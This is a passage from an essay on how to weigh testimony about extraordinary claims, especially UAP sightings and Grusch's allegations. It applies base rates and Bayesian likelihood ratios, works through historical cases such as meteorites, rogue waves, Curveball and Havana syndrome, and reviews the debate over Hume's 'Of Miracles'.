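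The Phoenix accounts may show the same drift outside a laboratory. Of the reports from 1997, 32 per cent described a solid object and 63 per cent described separate lights. Of those from later years, after television had made the giant craft famous, 38 per cent described a solid object and 51 per cent described separate lights. The first group has only about 50 accounts and the second about 70, so chance could produce a change of that size.

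Accuracy rates from line-ups don't apply directly to sightings in the sky. Witnesses at a line-up try to recognise a face they have already seen, and in many of these experiments the culprit is present half the time. Under that condition, 95 per cent accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 19. That is good evidence for identifying a burglar, but far too weak to establish the presence of a craft with prior odds of one in a million. The advice about timing does apply to sightings. A pilot's first account, recorded with the questions that prompted it and how sure the pilot was, is better evidence than a more vivid account from years later.

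### Why puzzling reports pile up

By June 2024 AARO had 392 reports from the Federal Aviation Administration, which were all the UAP reports civil aviation had logged in three years. American air traffic controllers handle roughly 45,000 flights a day, so this is about one report for every 125,000 flights. Reliable crews could produce all 392 reports by failing to recognise something ordinary, and reporting it, on about one flight in 125,000.

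At that rate, there is about a 98 per cent chance of at least one report in any eleven days. News that some airline crew has seen something inexplicable is therefore almost certain to arrive whether or not extraordinary craft exist, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A report from one particular flight you had chosen beforehand would be much stronger evidence, because the false-report rate for that flight is one in 125,000. People usually hear about a sighting because it was strange, and then judge it as if they had chosen the witness at random.

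The most mistaken reports are also the most likely to be prominent. In the Zond IV files, Hartmann found that excited witnesses wrote the longest and most detailed accounts, while people who more or less recognised the re-entry wrote briefly or not at all. One of them didn't think it was unusual until the television news suggested it was. The two longest unsolicited reports described a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows. Detail is normally a reason to trust a witness, but someone who ranked these reports by detail would put those two mistaken ones first.

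While working on the study, Hartmann, a trained astronomer, looked out of an airliner, saw a grey disc fly smoothly past in the distance, and began taking notes. Then he saw an ordinary airliner moving in the same way turn into a grey disc, and realised that it had passed behind the hot exhaust from his own aircraft's engine. If the pilot hadn't happened to bank at the right moment, Hartmann would have filed a careful, honest report of a disc that he couldn't identify.

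### Are the unresolved cases different?

In *Statement by Dr. J. Allen Hynek* (1968), Hynek explained that obvious misidentifications had never concerned him and that he was interested in a small set of baffling reports by serious, articulate people. From that point of view, nobody should have been arguing about AARO's 370 ordinary cases.

Since AARO can resolve only what it understands, all 370 of its resolved cases would have ordinary explanations whether or not its archive held a few extraordinary craft. The 370 also aren't a random sample of AARO's 1,870 cases. Satellite flares are over-represented because anyone can calculate where a satellite was. If the sample were random, it would show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.8 per cent of AARO's cases, or about 15, are extraordinary.

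However, cases are archived for lack of data, even if they are mundane, and old cases are sometimes reopened. At the end of May 2024, 174 cases were awaiting final approval. Over the next year AARO resolved 256 cases from earlier periods, so at least 82 of them had not been awaiting approval. All of those turned out to be ordinary, although software for recognising flares can only identify flares.

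If every case has an ordinary explanation, better data should leave fewer cases unexplained. *Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14*, a 1955 Air Force study, found the opposite. About a third of the cases its analysts rated excellent remained unknown, compared with less than a fifth of the poorest. This is probably the best statistical argument on Hynek's side. Its weakness is that the analysts could also file a case under "insufficient information", which removed many poor cases that would otherwise have counted as unknown.

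Bullard takes Hynek's approach further with 697 unexplained cases from pilots, scientists, military personnel and lookouts. Of these, 37 per cent describe a disc, and 25 per cent describe an object that flies fast, stops suddenly and flies off again. He thinks these recurring features suggest a single cause. But he chose detailed cases that remained unexplained, and a sudden stop makes a sighting hard to explain, so his selection could produce some of the consistency. Comparing these cases with explained ones from the same kinds of observer would help to show how much.

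Three kinds of data would test whether the unresolved cases really differ:

- **A random sample of the archive.** AARO could draw a hundred archived cases by lot and give each the effort it gives its most promising ones. The share that turned out to be ordinary would apply to the whole archive, as the share among the 370 does not.
- **Crews who saw a known object.** Buettner and colleagues want to use their method to warn pilots of satellite displays. The same calculation could list every flight that had a bright flare in view on a given night. Comparing that list with the reports would show how many crews said nothing, how many reported a light and how many described a craft, which is the false-report rate with its proper denominator.
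- **Cases with a measured distance.** Kopparapu told Hanks that distance would ideally be measured over time. If impossible accelerations disappear in cases that have such measurements, misjudged distance is a good explanation for the rest. If they survive, the case for something extraordinary becomes much stronger.

None of these rates applies to a man who reports what he heard from colleagues and read in documents. How often pilots misjudge a light is weak evidence of how often intelligence officers misunderstand a secret programme. AARO has a website for people who claim first-hand knowledge of government UAP programmes, and 262 people used it in the year to May 2025. AARO judged 255 of them outside its scope and asked the other seven for interviews, but its annual report gives no outcome for those seven. Estimating an error rate for insiders would require knowing how many people have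 made such claims and how many of them proved right.

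## Compare the claim with earlier cases

Nobody has made that count of insiders, so people who argue about Grusch cite earlier cases instead. Believers often mention meteorites, which most scholars dismissed until about 1800, and doubters often mention the Loch Ness monster.

### Choosing the cases

A reference class is the set of similar past cases that someone uses to estimate how often a claim proves true. Every claim belongs to many such sets. The neighbour who reported a living dodo has made hundreds of remarks about birds, nearly all of them true. Everyone else who has reported a living dodo in the last two centuries has been wrong. People who report a living bird of some lost species are usually wrong too, but in 1948 a doctor found living takahe, large flightless birds that New Zealand naturalists had given up as extinct. The neighbour's report therefore looks nearly certain, almost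 certainly false or unlikely, depending on the class.

The logician John Venn described this problem in 1866. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which works well for car insurance. For Grusch, narrow classes, such as sworn accounts of hidden craft by intelligence officers, contain almost no settled cases, and broad ones are barely relevant to his claim.

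Relying on famous cases distorts the count further. Suppose that people have made 1,000 extraordinary reports and ten were true. If popular books tell the story of eight of those ten, and of only four of the 990 false ones, their readers will think that two in three extraordinary reports are true, when the real figure is one in a hundred. Someone who reads only about hoaxes will conclude that none are true.

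*The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (Knuth, Ailleris et al., 2025) begins with a list of things that people reported in the sky and science later explained, including meteors, auroras, ball lightning and sprites. The list is accurate, but one could also compile an accurate list of reports that turned out to be false, such as the canals on Mars, the Cottingley fairies and N-rays (a supposed form of radiation that only its French discoverers and their associates reported seeing).

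The seven cases below are a mixture. They are still a choice, and the choice matters at the end.

### Stones from the sky

In September 1768 people near Lucé, in France, saw a stone fall, and the Academy of Sciences in Paris obtained it. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed it and concluded that it was an earthly stone struck by lightning. Although they had witnesses and a specimen, they got it wrong because no theory they accepted allowed for stones in the sky. *L'Aigle Meteorite Fall of 1803* (Ybarra, 2018) explains that scholars also distrusted reports of falls because most reached them second-hand from the countryside.

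The German physicist Ernst Chladni argued in 1794 that stones reported to have fallen from the sky came from space. He had noticed that people reported fireballs and falling stones together, and that the stones resembled one another. But according to Smithsonian Magazine, he had never visited a fall or interviewed a witness, and he relied on old accounts that critics thought were folk tales.

Two things changed scholars' minds. In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon showed that stones from separate falls closely resembled one another but not known rocks on Earth. Then, on 26 April 1803, nearly 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy, and the Academy sent a young physicist, Jean-Baptiste Biot, to investigate. He sought out very different kinds of witness, considered how credible and biased each was, and compared the fallen stones with the local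 rock.

Historians differ on what persuaded scientists that meteorites come from space. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* treats L'Aigle as the turning point, with Biot ruling out every explanation except an extraterrestrial one. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, thinks the chemistry had already persuaded leading scientists a year earlier and that L'Aigle won over the rest.

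Marvin also shows that accepting what the witnesses saw did not settle Chladni's conclusion about where the stones came from. By 1803 nearly everyone accepted that stones fall, but respectable people, including Laplace, thought that volcanoes on the moon might be throwing them at us. That idea lasted until about 1860, and measured orbits finally proved in the 1950s that meteorites come from within the solar system.

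Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, call meteorites the core example of a discovery that relied on eyewitnesses, with the public pushing for acceptance and scientists resisting. Scientists did resist, but this account gives the chemists too little credit, since eyewitness reports had existed for centuries without persuading anyone who wasn't there.

### Lights above storms, and very large waves

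A letter in *Nature* in 1886 described darts of light that rose from a thundercloud and looked more like rockets than lightning. Pilots later saw similar things, and many kept quiet about them. In the 1920s, the Scottish physicist C. T. R. Wilson calculated that a big storm could set off an electrical discharge in the thin air far above it, so the reports didn't conflict with theory, but there was no physical record to support them.

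In July 1989, John Winckler and his students at the University of Minnesota were testing a sensitive camera for a rocket flight when they accidentally filmed two columns of light above a distant storm. Researchers who then looked for these flashes, now called sprites, found them almost at once. In 1993, Walter Lyons recorded more than 200 in a single night from a ridge in Colorado. Sprites last a small fraction of a second, which helps explain why testimony about them had been patchy for a century.

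Sailors had more trouble getting their reports of huge waves believed. In 1826 the French explorer Jules Dumont d'Urville, backed by officers, reported waves of more than 30 metres in the Indian Ocean, and the physicist François Arago ridiculed him. On 1 January 1995 a downward-pointing laser on the Draupner gas platform in the North Sea measured a wave 25.6 metres from trough to crest. Its crest was 18.5 metres above the mean water level. The storm's significant wave height (roughly, the average of the highest third of the waves) was 11.9 metres.

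The simplest standard theory treats the sea as a sum of many small independent waves. If $H_s$ is the significant wave height, the chances that a given wave exceeds a height $H$, or that its crest exceeds $c$, are about

$$P(\text{height}>H)=e^{-2(H/H_s)^2}\qquad P(\text{crest}>c)=e^{-8(c/H_s)^2}$$

For Draupner, the height comes out at about one wave in 10,000, which a storm like that would produce in a day and a half. The crest comes out at one in 250 million. With a wave every 12 seconds, that means about 95 years of uninterrupted storm. (Real crests are sharper than the simple theory allows, and corrections for this make the crest much less improbable.)

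So an engineer who relied on the simple theory had a reason to blame the instrument. However, the wave had also damaged equipment on a temporary deck, which confirmed the reading. In 2019 researchers reproduced a scaled-down Draupner wave in an Edinburgh tank by making two sets of waves cross at a steep angle. This evidence shows that d'Urville was right about the kind of wave, but it doesn't confirm the height he gave, since a man on a pitching deck could easily overestimate by ten metres.

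### Insiders who described mass data collection

Meteorites and waves have nobody trying to hide them. For a closer match to Grusch, one needs insiders talking about a secret.

In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, said publicly that equipment in a San Francisco office copied internet traffic and fed it into a locked room that only people cleared by the National Security Agency (NSA) could enter. He had worked on the wiring himself and brought company documents, including diagrams. He hadn't seen what the machines inside the room did with the traffic, so that part was a well-informed inference. Customers sued AT&T, but Congress gave the phone companies immunity in 2008 and the case never went to trial.

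William Binney left the NSA in 2001 after more than thirty years there. By 2012 he was saying publicly that the agency was collecting records of the communications of nearly all Americans. His claims about the years after 2001 relied on former colleagues and on his knowledge of what the systems could do.

In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, proved the bulk collection of phone records that Clapper had denied to the Senate. They also described the collection of internet traffic from American companies' cables, which fits Klein's account. The documents gave less support to Binney's larger claims. They don't establish that the agency held copies of most American emails, as he had said he believed.

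The technology in these accounts was ordinary, so the question was whether officials would use it this way and conceal it. In 1975 a Senate committee had exposed an earlier NSA programme of reading Americans' telegrams, and anyone who remembered it had reason to put the prior probability well above one in a million.

### Curveball and the laboratories on trucks

Curveball, the Iraqi informant who misled American intelligence before the 2003 invasion, said he had helped build laboratories on trucks for making germ weapons. He gave many details, including the layout of the sites and an accident that killed a dozen people. Between January 2000 and September 2001, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told German intelligence.

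A commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb told President Bush in March 2005 that virtually all American intelligence about the mobile laboratories came from this one man, and that he was a fabricator. Three other sources had seemed to corroborate him, but each supplied only one report. The Pentagon warned in 2002 that one of the three was inventing things, but it failed to withdraw his report, and analysts kept using it. Another recanted after the invasion.

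Only one American official had met Curveball before the war, on a visit in May 2000 to have him medically tested. The official suspected that Curveball was hung over, and raised doubts about him shortly before Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003.

Analysts could check some of Curveball's story without meeting him. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route the trucks supposedly took at one site, but analysts reasoned that the wall might be there to fool satellites. Explaining away contrary evidence like this can make a claim impossible to disprove. CIA officers put the discrepancies to Curveball in March 2004, he couldn't explain them, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. He admitted in 2011 that he had made up the story.

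Physical evidence that seemed to support Curveball's account made the error worse. In the spring of 2003, coalition forces found two odd trailers in Iraq. People inspected them with Curveball's description in mind, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency quickly published a paper that identified them as biological weapons plants. The American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen, which Iraqi officials had said was for weather balloons.

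### Loch Ness

Modern sightings of a monster in Loch Ness began in 1933, and an enthusiasts' register now lists more than 1,100. Many witnesses were surely sincere, but the best-known photograph, from 1934, was a hoax made with a toy submarine.

If people have been seeing a real animal in Loch Ness for ninety years, there must be a breeding population, and anybody can search the lake for it. In 1987 about two dozen boats swept the loch with sonar and got a few contacts that nobody could identify. In 2018 the geneticist Neil Gemmell and his colleagues sequenced DNA in water samples from all over the loch. They found no reptile DNA but a lot of eel DNA. Gemmell pointed out that DNA doesn't show an eel's size, so a very large one remains possible. The monster can never be formally ruled out, but the evidence for it hasn't improved since 1933, even though cameras and sonar have improved enormously.

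### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began to report headaches, vertigo, strange noises and pressure in the head. More than 1,400 people connected with the US government have since reported such episodes, according to Silverman's *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (2026). Many of them believe a foreign state, probably Russia, attacked them with a microwave beam or something similar.

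The claim that patients had symptoms should be judged separately from the claim that an attack caused them. Every agency that contributed to the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) accepted that the symptoms were genuine and the witnesses honest. The dispute is about the cause, which no patient could observe.

The accounts in CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome* vary, although the reporters were struck that people who had never met told the same story. An FBI agent felt something like a dentist's drill in her ear, a retired Air Force officer felt something like a punch in the throat, and Marc Polymeropoulos, a former CIA officer, woke up with vertigo in a Moscow hotel and heard nothing. Lillis reported in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about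 ‘Havana Syndrome’* that officials have also said other causes explain the vast majority of cases.

There is some evidence for a mechanism behind Havana syndrome. A panel of experts concluded in 2022 that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the core symptoms. Four unnamed people told Strobel and Nakashima (*CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway*) that in 2024 a Norwegian government scientist who thought such devices were harmless built one, turned it on himself to prove the point, and fell ill. One of the four said that the scientist's symptoms differed from a classic case. The story is striking because the result went against his own opinion, but the test had only one subject, who knew when the machine was on.

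According to CBS News' confidential sources, undercover agents also bought a portable microwave weapon from a Russian criminal network in 2024, and military tests on rats and sheep produced injuries like the patients'. The reporters saw neither the weapon nor the classified videos that supposedly show people being hit. So physical evidence may well exist, but the public has only testimony about it. Even a working weapon would show only that such an attack was possible, not that one took place in Havana.

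American spy agencies overheard foreign adversaries expressing surprise at the incidents, which counts against the attack theory. William Burns, who ran the CIA under President Biden, took the job expecting to find that Russia was responsible, but gradually changed his mind. In the January 2025 assessment, five of seven agencies judged foreign responsibility "very unlikely". Another thought there was about an even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon on a small number of people, and the last thought there was about the same chance that someone had developed such a weapon. Both had low confidence in their judgments.

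In June 2026 Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, withdrew that assessment and its 2023 predecessor, saying that analysts had left out relevant intelligence and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. On 8 December the House Intelligence Committee (2026) published the result of a four-year inquiry, accusing CIA officials and some researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of interfering with medical findings and covering up the interference. The investigators conducted 74 interviews and reviewed some 45,000 pages of documents, according to Scribner (2026), in *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour*. Republicans led the inquiry, and Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, disputes some of the findings but accepts that officers were mistreated. NIH is now investigating its own studies.

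The committee didn't establish what caused the incidents or whether a foreign government was behind them. Its findings mostly weaken the evidence against injury. The NIH study had found no brain injury visible on MRI scans, and that result counts for less if officials tampered with the study. The result was never very strong, since some patients were examined more than 1,400 days after falling ill. But discrediting the study wouldn't show that the patients were injured. *Clinical presentation and engagement with a cognitive rehabilitation clinic* (Marshall, Sullivan and French, 2026), by doctors at the military hospital Walter Reed, supplied a little evidence of injury in August. It found that 40 patients scored within normal limits on the whole but below them on processing speed, which many conditions can slow.

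At the end of 2026, the United States has no official explanation in force. The committee is asking the government to set up an honest process for finding one, and a government task force is at work. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the task force's contractors include a phone-tracking company.

### What the true reports had in common

| Claim | First-hand or hearsay? | Repeatable? | Who could check? | What settled it? |
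|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones fall from the sky | First-hand, but scholars mostly heard it second-hand | Yes, at unpredictable times, and the stones remain | Anyone with a few stones and a laboratory | Chemistry in 1802 and Biot's inquiry in 1803, nine years after Chladni's book |
| Lights above thunderstorms | First-hand | Yes, over many large storms | Anyone with a sensitive camera | Film in 1989, 103 years after the letter in *Nature* |
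| Rogue waves | First-hand | Yes, at unpredictable times | Anyone with instruments at sea | The Draupner reading in 1995, 169 years after d'Urville's report |
| Mass data collection | Klein mostly first-hand, Binney partly hearsay | It went on continuously | People with clearances | Secret documents in 2013, seven years after Klein |
| Iraqi laboratories on trucks | Falsely first-hand, and relayed to Washington | It would have gone on continuously | German intelligence and weapons inspectors | Questioning in 2004 and a failed search, four years after the first reports |
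| Loch Ness monster | First-hand | Sightings recur | Anyone with a boat | Nothing conclusive, though sonar and DNA surveys found no monster |
| Havana attacks | First-hand for symptoms, inference for attacks | Not on demand | Doctors, often late, and agencies with secret files | Still open after ten years |

First-hand testimony doesn't distinguish the true reports from the others, since people at Loch Ness saw something with their own eyes and Curveball said he had. Sincerity and detail don't distinguish them either. Curveball, who was lying, gave more detail than anyone. Experts believed him and scoffed at d'Urville, who was right, so their early reaction is also a poor guide.

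A more useful comparison is how far each claim went beyond what the witnesses saw. The people at L'Aigle said that stones had fallen, and Klein said that cables ran into a locked room. Both claims stayed close to what the witnesses had seen. The broader claims, that the stones came from space and that most American emails were being copied, took much longer to establish or are still unproved.

The true reports also told strangers where to point an instrument or which document to ask for, and the evidence improved when they managed to do so. Curveball's story could be checked too, and the check contradicted it. A checkable claim can therefore be false, but it runs a serious risk of being exposed. It is a bad sign if the evidence for a claim remains as unclear as it was at the start despite decades of improving instruments, unless someone with the power to do so is keeping the instruments away.

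### What a short list can't tell you

Four of the six settled claims were true, counting Loch Ness as settled. These cases were chosen because they are well known and instructive, so that proportion reflects only the choice of examples. Even if they had been a random sample of extraordinary claims, the share of all such claims that are true could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent.

The list also favours claims that could be settled. Sprites and rogue waves recur, so instruments eventually recorded them. A real event that happened once and left no trace would not appear in the table as a true report, so repeatability looks like a mark of truth partly because such events are excluded. Secret programmes are subject to a similar bias. Klein's account is included because documents leaked. Any insiders who told the truth about programmes that have stayed hidden are missing, as are the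 many who misunderstood what they saw and were forgotten.

Earlier cases can shift a starting estimate, but by different amounts for different parts of Grusch's claim. Governments have run large secret programmes and denied them, so the claim that officials are hiding a programme has true precedents and deserves a prior that reflects them, but the claim that the programme holds craft no human made has no such precedent. It could still be true, as reports of falling stones were despite having no accepted precedent in 1768. But this second part accounts for nearly all of the claim's improbability, and the surveillance documents of 2013 don't make it more likely.

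## Turning testimony into a probability

Earlier cases supply a starting estimate, which the testimony should then change. The most famous attempt to work out by how much is "Of Miracles", a chapter of Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume thought of the argument in the 1730s at a Jesuit college in France, while a Jesuit was telling him about a miracle there. The Jesuit objected that the argument would count equally against the Gospels, and Hume jokingly accepted this as a sufficient answer, as Earman recounts in *Hume's Abject Failure*.

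### Hume's rule

Suppose a man tells you that he saw a dead person come back to life. Hume would compare the chance that the man is lying or mistaken with the chance that the dead person really revived, and reject whichever would be the greater miracle. So testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event.

Hume defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. People in every age and country have seen the dead stay dead, and he treated all that experience as evidence against any report of a dead man returning to life. Someone can sensibly weigh testimony against experience in this way and still be wrong. Hume's own example is an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice and, Hume thought, reasoned "justly".

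Readers have long disagreed about whether Hume meant that no testimony could ever be enough, or only that it would have to be very strong. His text supports both readings. In editions before 1768, he wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability. He then changed this to "has ever amounted to", which is only a claim about history. He also said he would believe that the whole earth was dark for eight days in January 1600 if authors in every language agreed on it. But if everyone agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died and come back a month later to reign for three more years, he would conclude that she had faked her death. He also continued to insist that no testimony could prove a miracle well enough to found a religion on it.

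The claim that no testimony could be enough, taken literally, requires a prior probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, objects that scientists spend a lot of time and money looking for things nobody has ever seen, such as the decay of a proton. That would be pointless if past experience had reduced their probability to zero.

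Hume probably didn't hold this view, though. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, cites a 1761 letter in which Hume wrote that proofs from experience come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one. Earman quotes the letter but leaves out that clause.

Earman distinguishes two claims. The Romans had a proverb about stories they wouldn't believe even from Cato, a man famous for his honesty. For any witness who sometimes errs, there is a story so improbable that you shouldn't believe it from that witness. It doesn't follow that some story is so improbable that no possible witness could establish it, because a low enough false-report rate can make up for any prior probability above zero, however small.

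### Price's reply

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes died, and in 1767 he cited it in a reply to Hume. (*The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013) suggests that Hume's chapter is what prompted Bayes to write, but this is conjecture, since Bayes's paper doesn't mention Hume and most of his notes are lost.)

Price pointed out that people often believe improbable things on slight testimony, and are right to. He imagined a newspaper that reports the truth two times in three. It prints nine unusual items, such as a man alive in his hundredth year, a death by lightning and a birth of triplets. Each is less probable than a mistake by that newspaper, so a reader who followed Hume would reject all nine, even though by assumption six are true.

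He concluded that only a wish to deceive or a danger of being mistaken makes testimony less reliable, and that the improbability of the event alone does not. On his view, any event reported by a witness who is right nine times in ten has a probability of nine in ten.

This goes too far, as one of Price's own examples shows. Someone draws a ball in the dark from 99 white balls and one black one, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that it was black. Price puts the odds that the report is true at nine to one. But over 1,000 draws, the witness will on average correctly report black on 9 of the 10 black draws and wrongly report it on 99 of the 990 white ones. Only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball are true, or one in twelve. Earman makes the same correction with an example from Laplace that uses an urn of a thousand balls.

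Price was much better on motives, and he anticipated Laplace's point about a witness with a stake in one number. If a group of friends had bet on a number, Price would doubt a man who knew about the bet and reported that the number had won, but he would believe a stranger who reported the same thing without knowing about the bet.

### Is the rule trivial?

Earman thinks Hume's rule is correct but useless. On his reading, it only forbids believing in a miracle until the testimony has made it more probable than not. George Campbell, a Scottish minister, made much the same complaint in his 1762 reply to Hume, calling the rule "a most certain truth" of no significance.

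Millican replies that Hume was comparing two quantities that we can estimate before combining them. One is how often this kind of testimony is false, which he writes as $f$. The other is how often the reported event happens, which he writes as $m$. Suppose the witness errs at the same rate whether or not the event happens. Then the chance of a true report is $m(1-f)$ and the chance of a false one is $(1-m)f$, so the report is probably true if

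$$m(1-f)>(1-m)f,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad m>f$$

This is Hume's rule, which Millican illustrates with a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that gives the right answer 999 times in 1,000. A patient who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition, because false alarms among healthy people far outnumber real cases. Most people assume that the patient almost certainly has it, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy. Millican credits Hume with spotting it more than two centuries before psychologists did.

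But the rule depends on the assumption that a kind of testimony has the same error rate whatever it reports. In 1967 a 100-to-1 outsider called Foinavon won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Suppose one radio announcement in 20 was wrong. The probability of Foinavon winning in that way was far lower than 1 in 20, so by Hume's rule listeners should not have believed the announcement. Yet they were right to believe it, because an announcer who made a mistake would hardly ever have made that one.

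### One ticket in 10,000

Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery of 10,000 tickets and gets it right 99 per cent of the time. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to print any of the losing numbers. You hold ticket 718, and you read that 718 has won.

In a million draws, your ticket wins about 100 times, and the newspaper correctly reports 99 of these wins. Other tickets win the remaining 999,900 draws, and the newspaper misreports 9,999 of them. Each misprint could name any of 9,999 losing tickets, so about one misprint names yours. You would therefore read about 100 reports that you had won, and 99 of them would be true.

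Suppose your neighbour with the hens holds one of the 10,000 tickets and tells you she has won. Only one ticket holder has. If 1 per cent of the losers also claim to have won, as a joke or because they misread the number, there are about 100 false claims for every true one, so her claim is about 1 per cent likely to be true.

| | Newspaper | Ticket holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this win before any report | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
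| Chance of the report if the win is real | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of this same report if it isn't | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 990,000 | 100 |
| Probability that the win is real | 99% | 1% |

The newspaper and the neighbour are each wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and the events they report each have a probability of one in 10,000. The newspaper's errors are spread over thousands of numbers, while the neighbour's are all false claims that she has won. Under Hume's rule, you would reject both reports because 1 per cent is far more than one in 10,000, but that is the right answer only for the neighbour.

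Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, shows that the rule becomes less accurate as the number of possible mistakes grows. With four possible outcomes and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, it is off by a factor of 3. With a lottery of 1,000 tickets, it is off by a factor of 999. He proposes a revised rule, that testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report of that event would be less probable than the event itself. This rule is less ambitious than Hume's, because applying it requires finding out how often people falsely report that kind of event, which is a question for psychology.

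Most reports of extraordinary things in the sky are closer to the neighbour's claim. Satellites, planets, balloons and burning debris differ greatly, but people who misjudge them tend to describe the same few shapes, as the witnesses to Zond IV did. Earman warns that there is no general answer for miracles, because the answer depends on the details of each case. If a man seems to walk across a lake, a false report is unlikely if the lake was actually empty, since few people would mistake an empty lake for a man, but more likely if he was hanging from invisible wires.

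### A thousand ordinary reports and one strange one

Often nobody knows the false-report rate. In *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, Palonen (2016) tries to estimate it from the reports themselves. Palonen objects that Hume's critics and defenders treat ordinary events as known facts, although most of what we know about them also comes from testimony.

In the model, $n$ witnesses report something ordinary and one reports something uncommon. There are two unknowns. The uncommon event happens at some rate $v$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and witnesses err at some rate $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. (Palonen writes the error rate as $d$.) All values in these ranges start out equally likely. A witness is as likely to mistake an ordinary event for an uncommon one as the reverse, so the chance of an ordinary report is

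$$(1-v)(1-q)+vq=1-v-q+2vq$$

The probability of a true uncommon report is $v(1-q)$, and the probability of a false one is $(1-v)q$. We can compare these by multiplying each by the chance of $n$ ordinary reports and adding up the results over all values of $v$ and $q$.

If $n$ is large, only tiny values of $v$ and $q$ could have produced so many ordinary reports. The chance of all $n$ is then close to $e^{-n(v+q)}$, and the factors $1-v$ and $1-q$ are close to 1. The two totals become

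$$\text{true: }\int v\,e^{-nv}dv\int e^{-nq}dq=\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac1n\qquad \text{false: }\int e^{-nv}dv\int q\,e^{-nq}dq=\frac1n\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}$$

A thousand ordinary reports are evidence that uncommon events are rare, and equally good evidence that witnesses rarely report one by mistake. The probabilities of an uncommon event and of a mistaken report of one are therefore equal, so an uncommon report is 50 per cent likely to be true. Palonen concludes that people should be more open-minded about odd reports, and mentions the discovery of quasicrystals, which many scientists at first refused to believe.

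Palonen then adds $l$ earlier reports of the uncommon event that turned out to be false. Each one multiplies both totals by $(1-v)q$, or roughly $q$. Since $\int q^k e^{-nq}dq=k!/n^{k+1}$, the totals become

$$\text{true: }\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{l!}{n^{l+1}}\qquad\text{false: }\frac1n\cdot\frac{(l+1)!}{n^{l+2}}$$

The powers of $n$ cancel, which leaves odds of 1 to $l+1$, or a probability of

$$\frac{1}{l+2}$$

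provided that ordinary reports vastly outnumber false ones.

| Known false reports of the uncommon kind | Probability that the next one is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 370 | 0.3% |

Palonen works out the case of three false reports and concludes that a few make little difference. This understates the effect, since three false reports lower the odds that the next one is true from even to four to one against. Extraordinary claims often come with far more than three. AARO traced 370 reports to ordinary causes in a single year. If all of them count as false reports of something uncommon, the model gives the next report a 1 in 372 probability of being true.

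### Are all reports alike?

Palonen's model treats every report as coming from the same pool. Millican gives a reason to doubt this. A person looking across a foggy Scottish loch at dusk could easily mistake a log for a sea monster, but would be unlikely to mistake a sea monster for a log. Palonen suspects that assuming extra errors in reports of uncommon things would be biased, and leaves the question for later work.

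The result of one half depends little on how often witnesses miss a real monster, because reports from people who saw ordinary things limit the rate of false alarms directly. But the result can be badly wrong if the ordinary reports and the strange one come from different conditions, since how people do in clear views shows little about how they do in fog. Suppose the thousand ordinary reports come from people who saw logs from the shore at noon, while the strange report was made in fog, where false alarms are 99 times as common. False reports then outnumber true ones by 99 to 1, and the probability falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

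The model also leaves out the possibility that the uncommon event never happens at all. Suppose you give that possibility an even chance before hearing any reports. This adds a term of $1/n^2$ to the false total, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{1/n^3}{1/n^3+1/n^3+1/n^2}=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

With a million ordinary reports, the strange one now has about one chance in a million of being true, where it had one in two before. So Hume's confidence in uniform experience comes back once we allow that some things may simply be impossible. (Palonen says plainly that the model doesn't compare different theories of how the world works.)

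Without that possibility, the model can greatly overestimate a claim's probability. If inspectors had exposed 370 perpetual motion machines as frauds, the formula would give the 371st a 0.3 per cent chance of working, which is far too high for a machine that would break the laws of thermodynamics.

The UAP figure has another weakness, because AARO's 370 cases weren't a random sample. An unresolved report might have a higher chance than 1 in 372 of being extraordinary, or a lower one if there is nothing extraordinary to see.

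### Sagan's maxim as a number

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence becomes precise once we decide how probable a claim has to be before we accept it:

$$\text{required likelihood ratio}=\frac{\text{target odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

| Prior probability | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 95% | Ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
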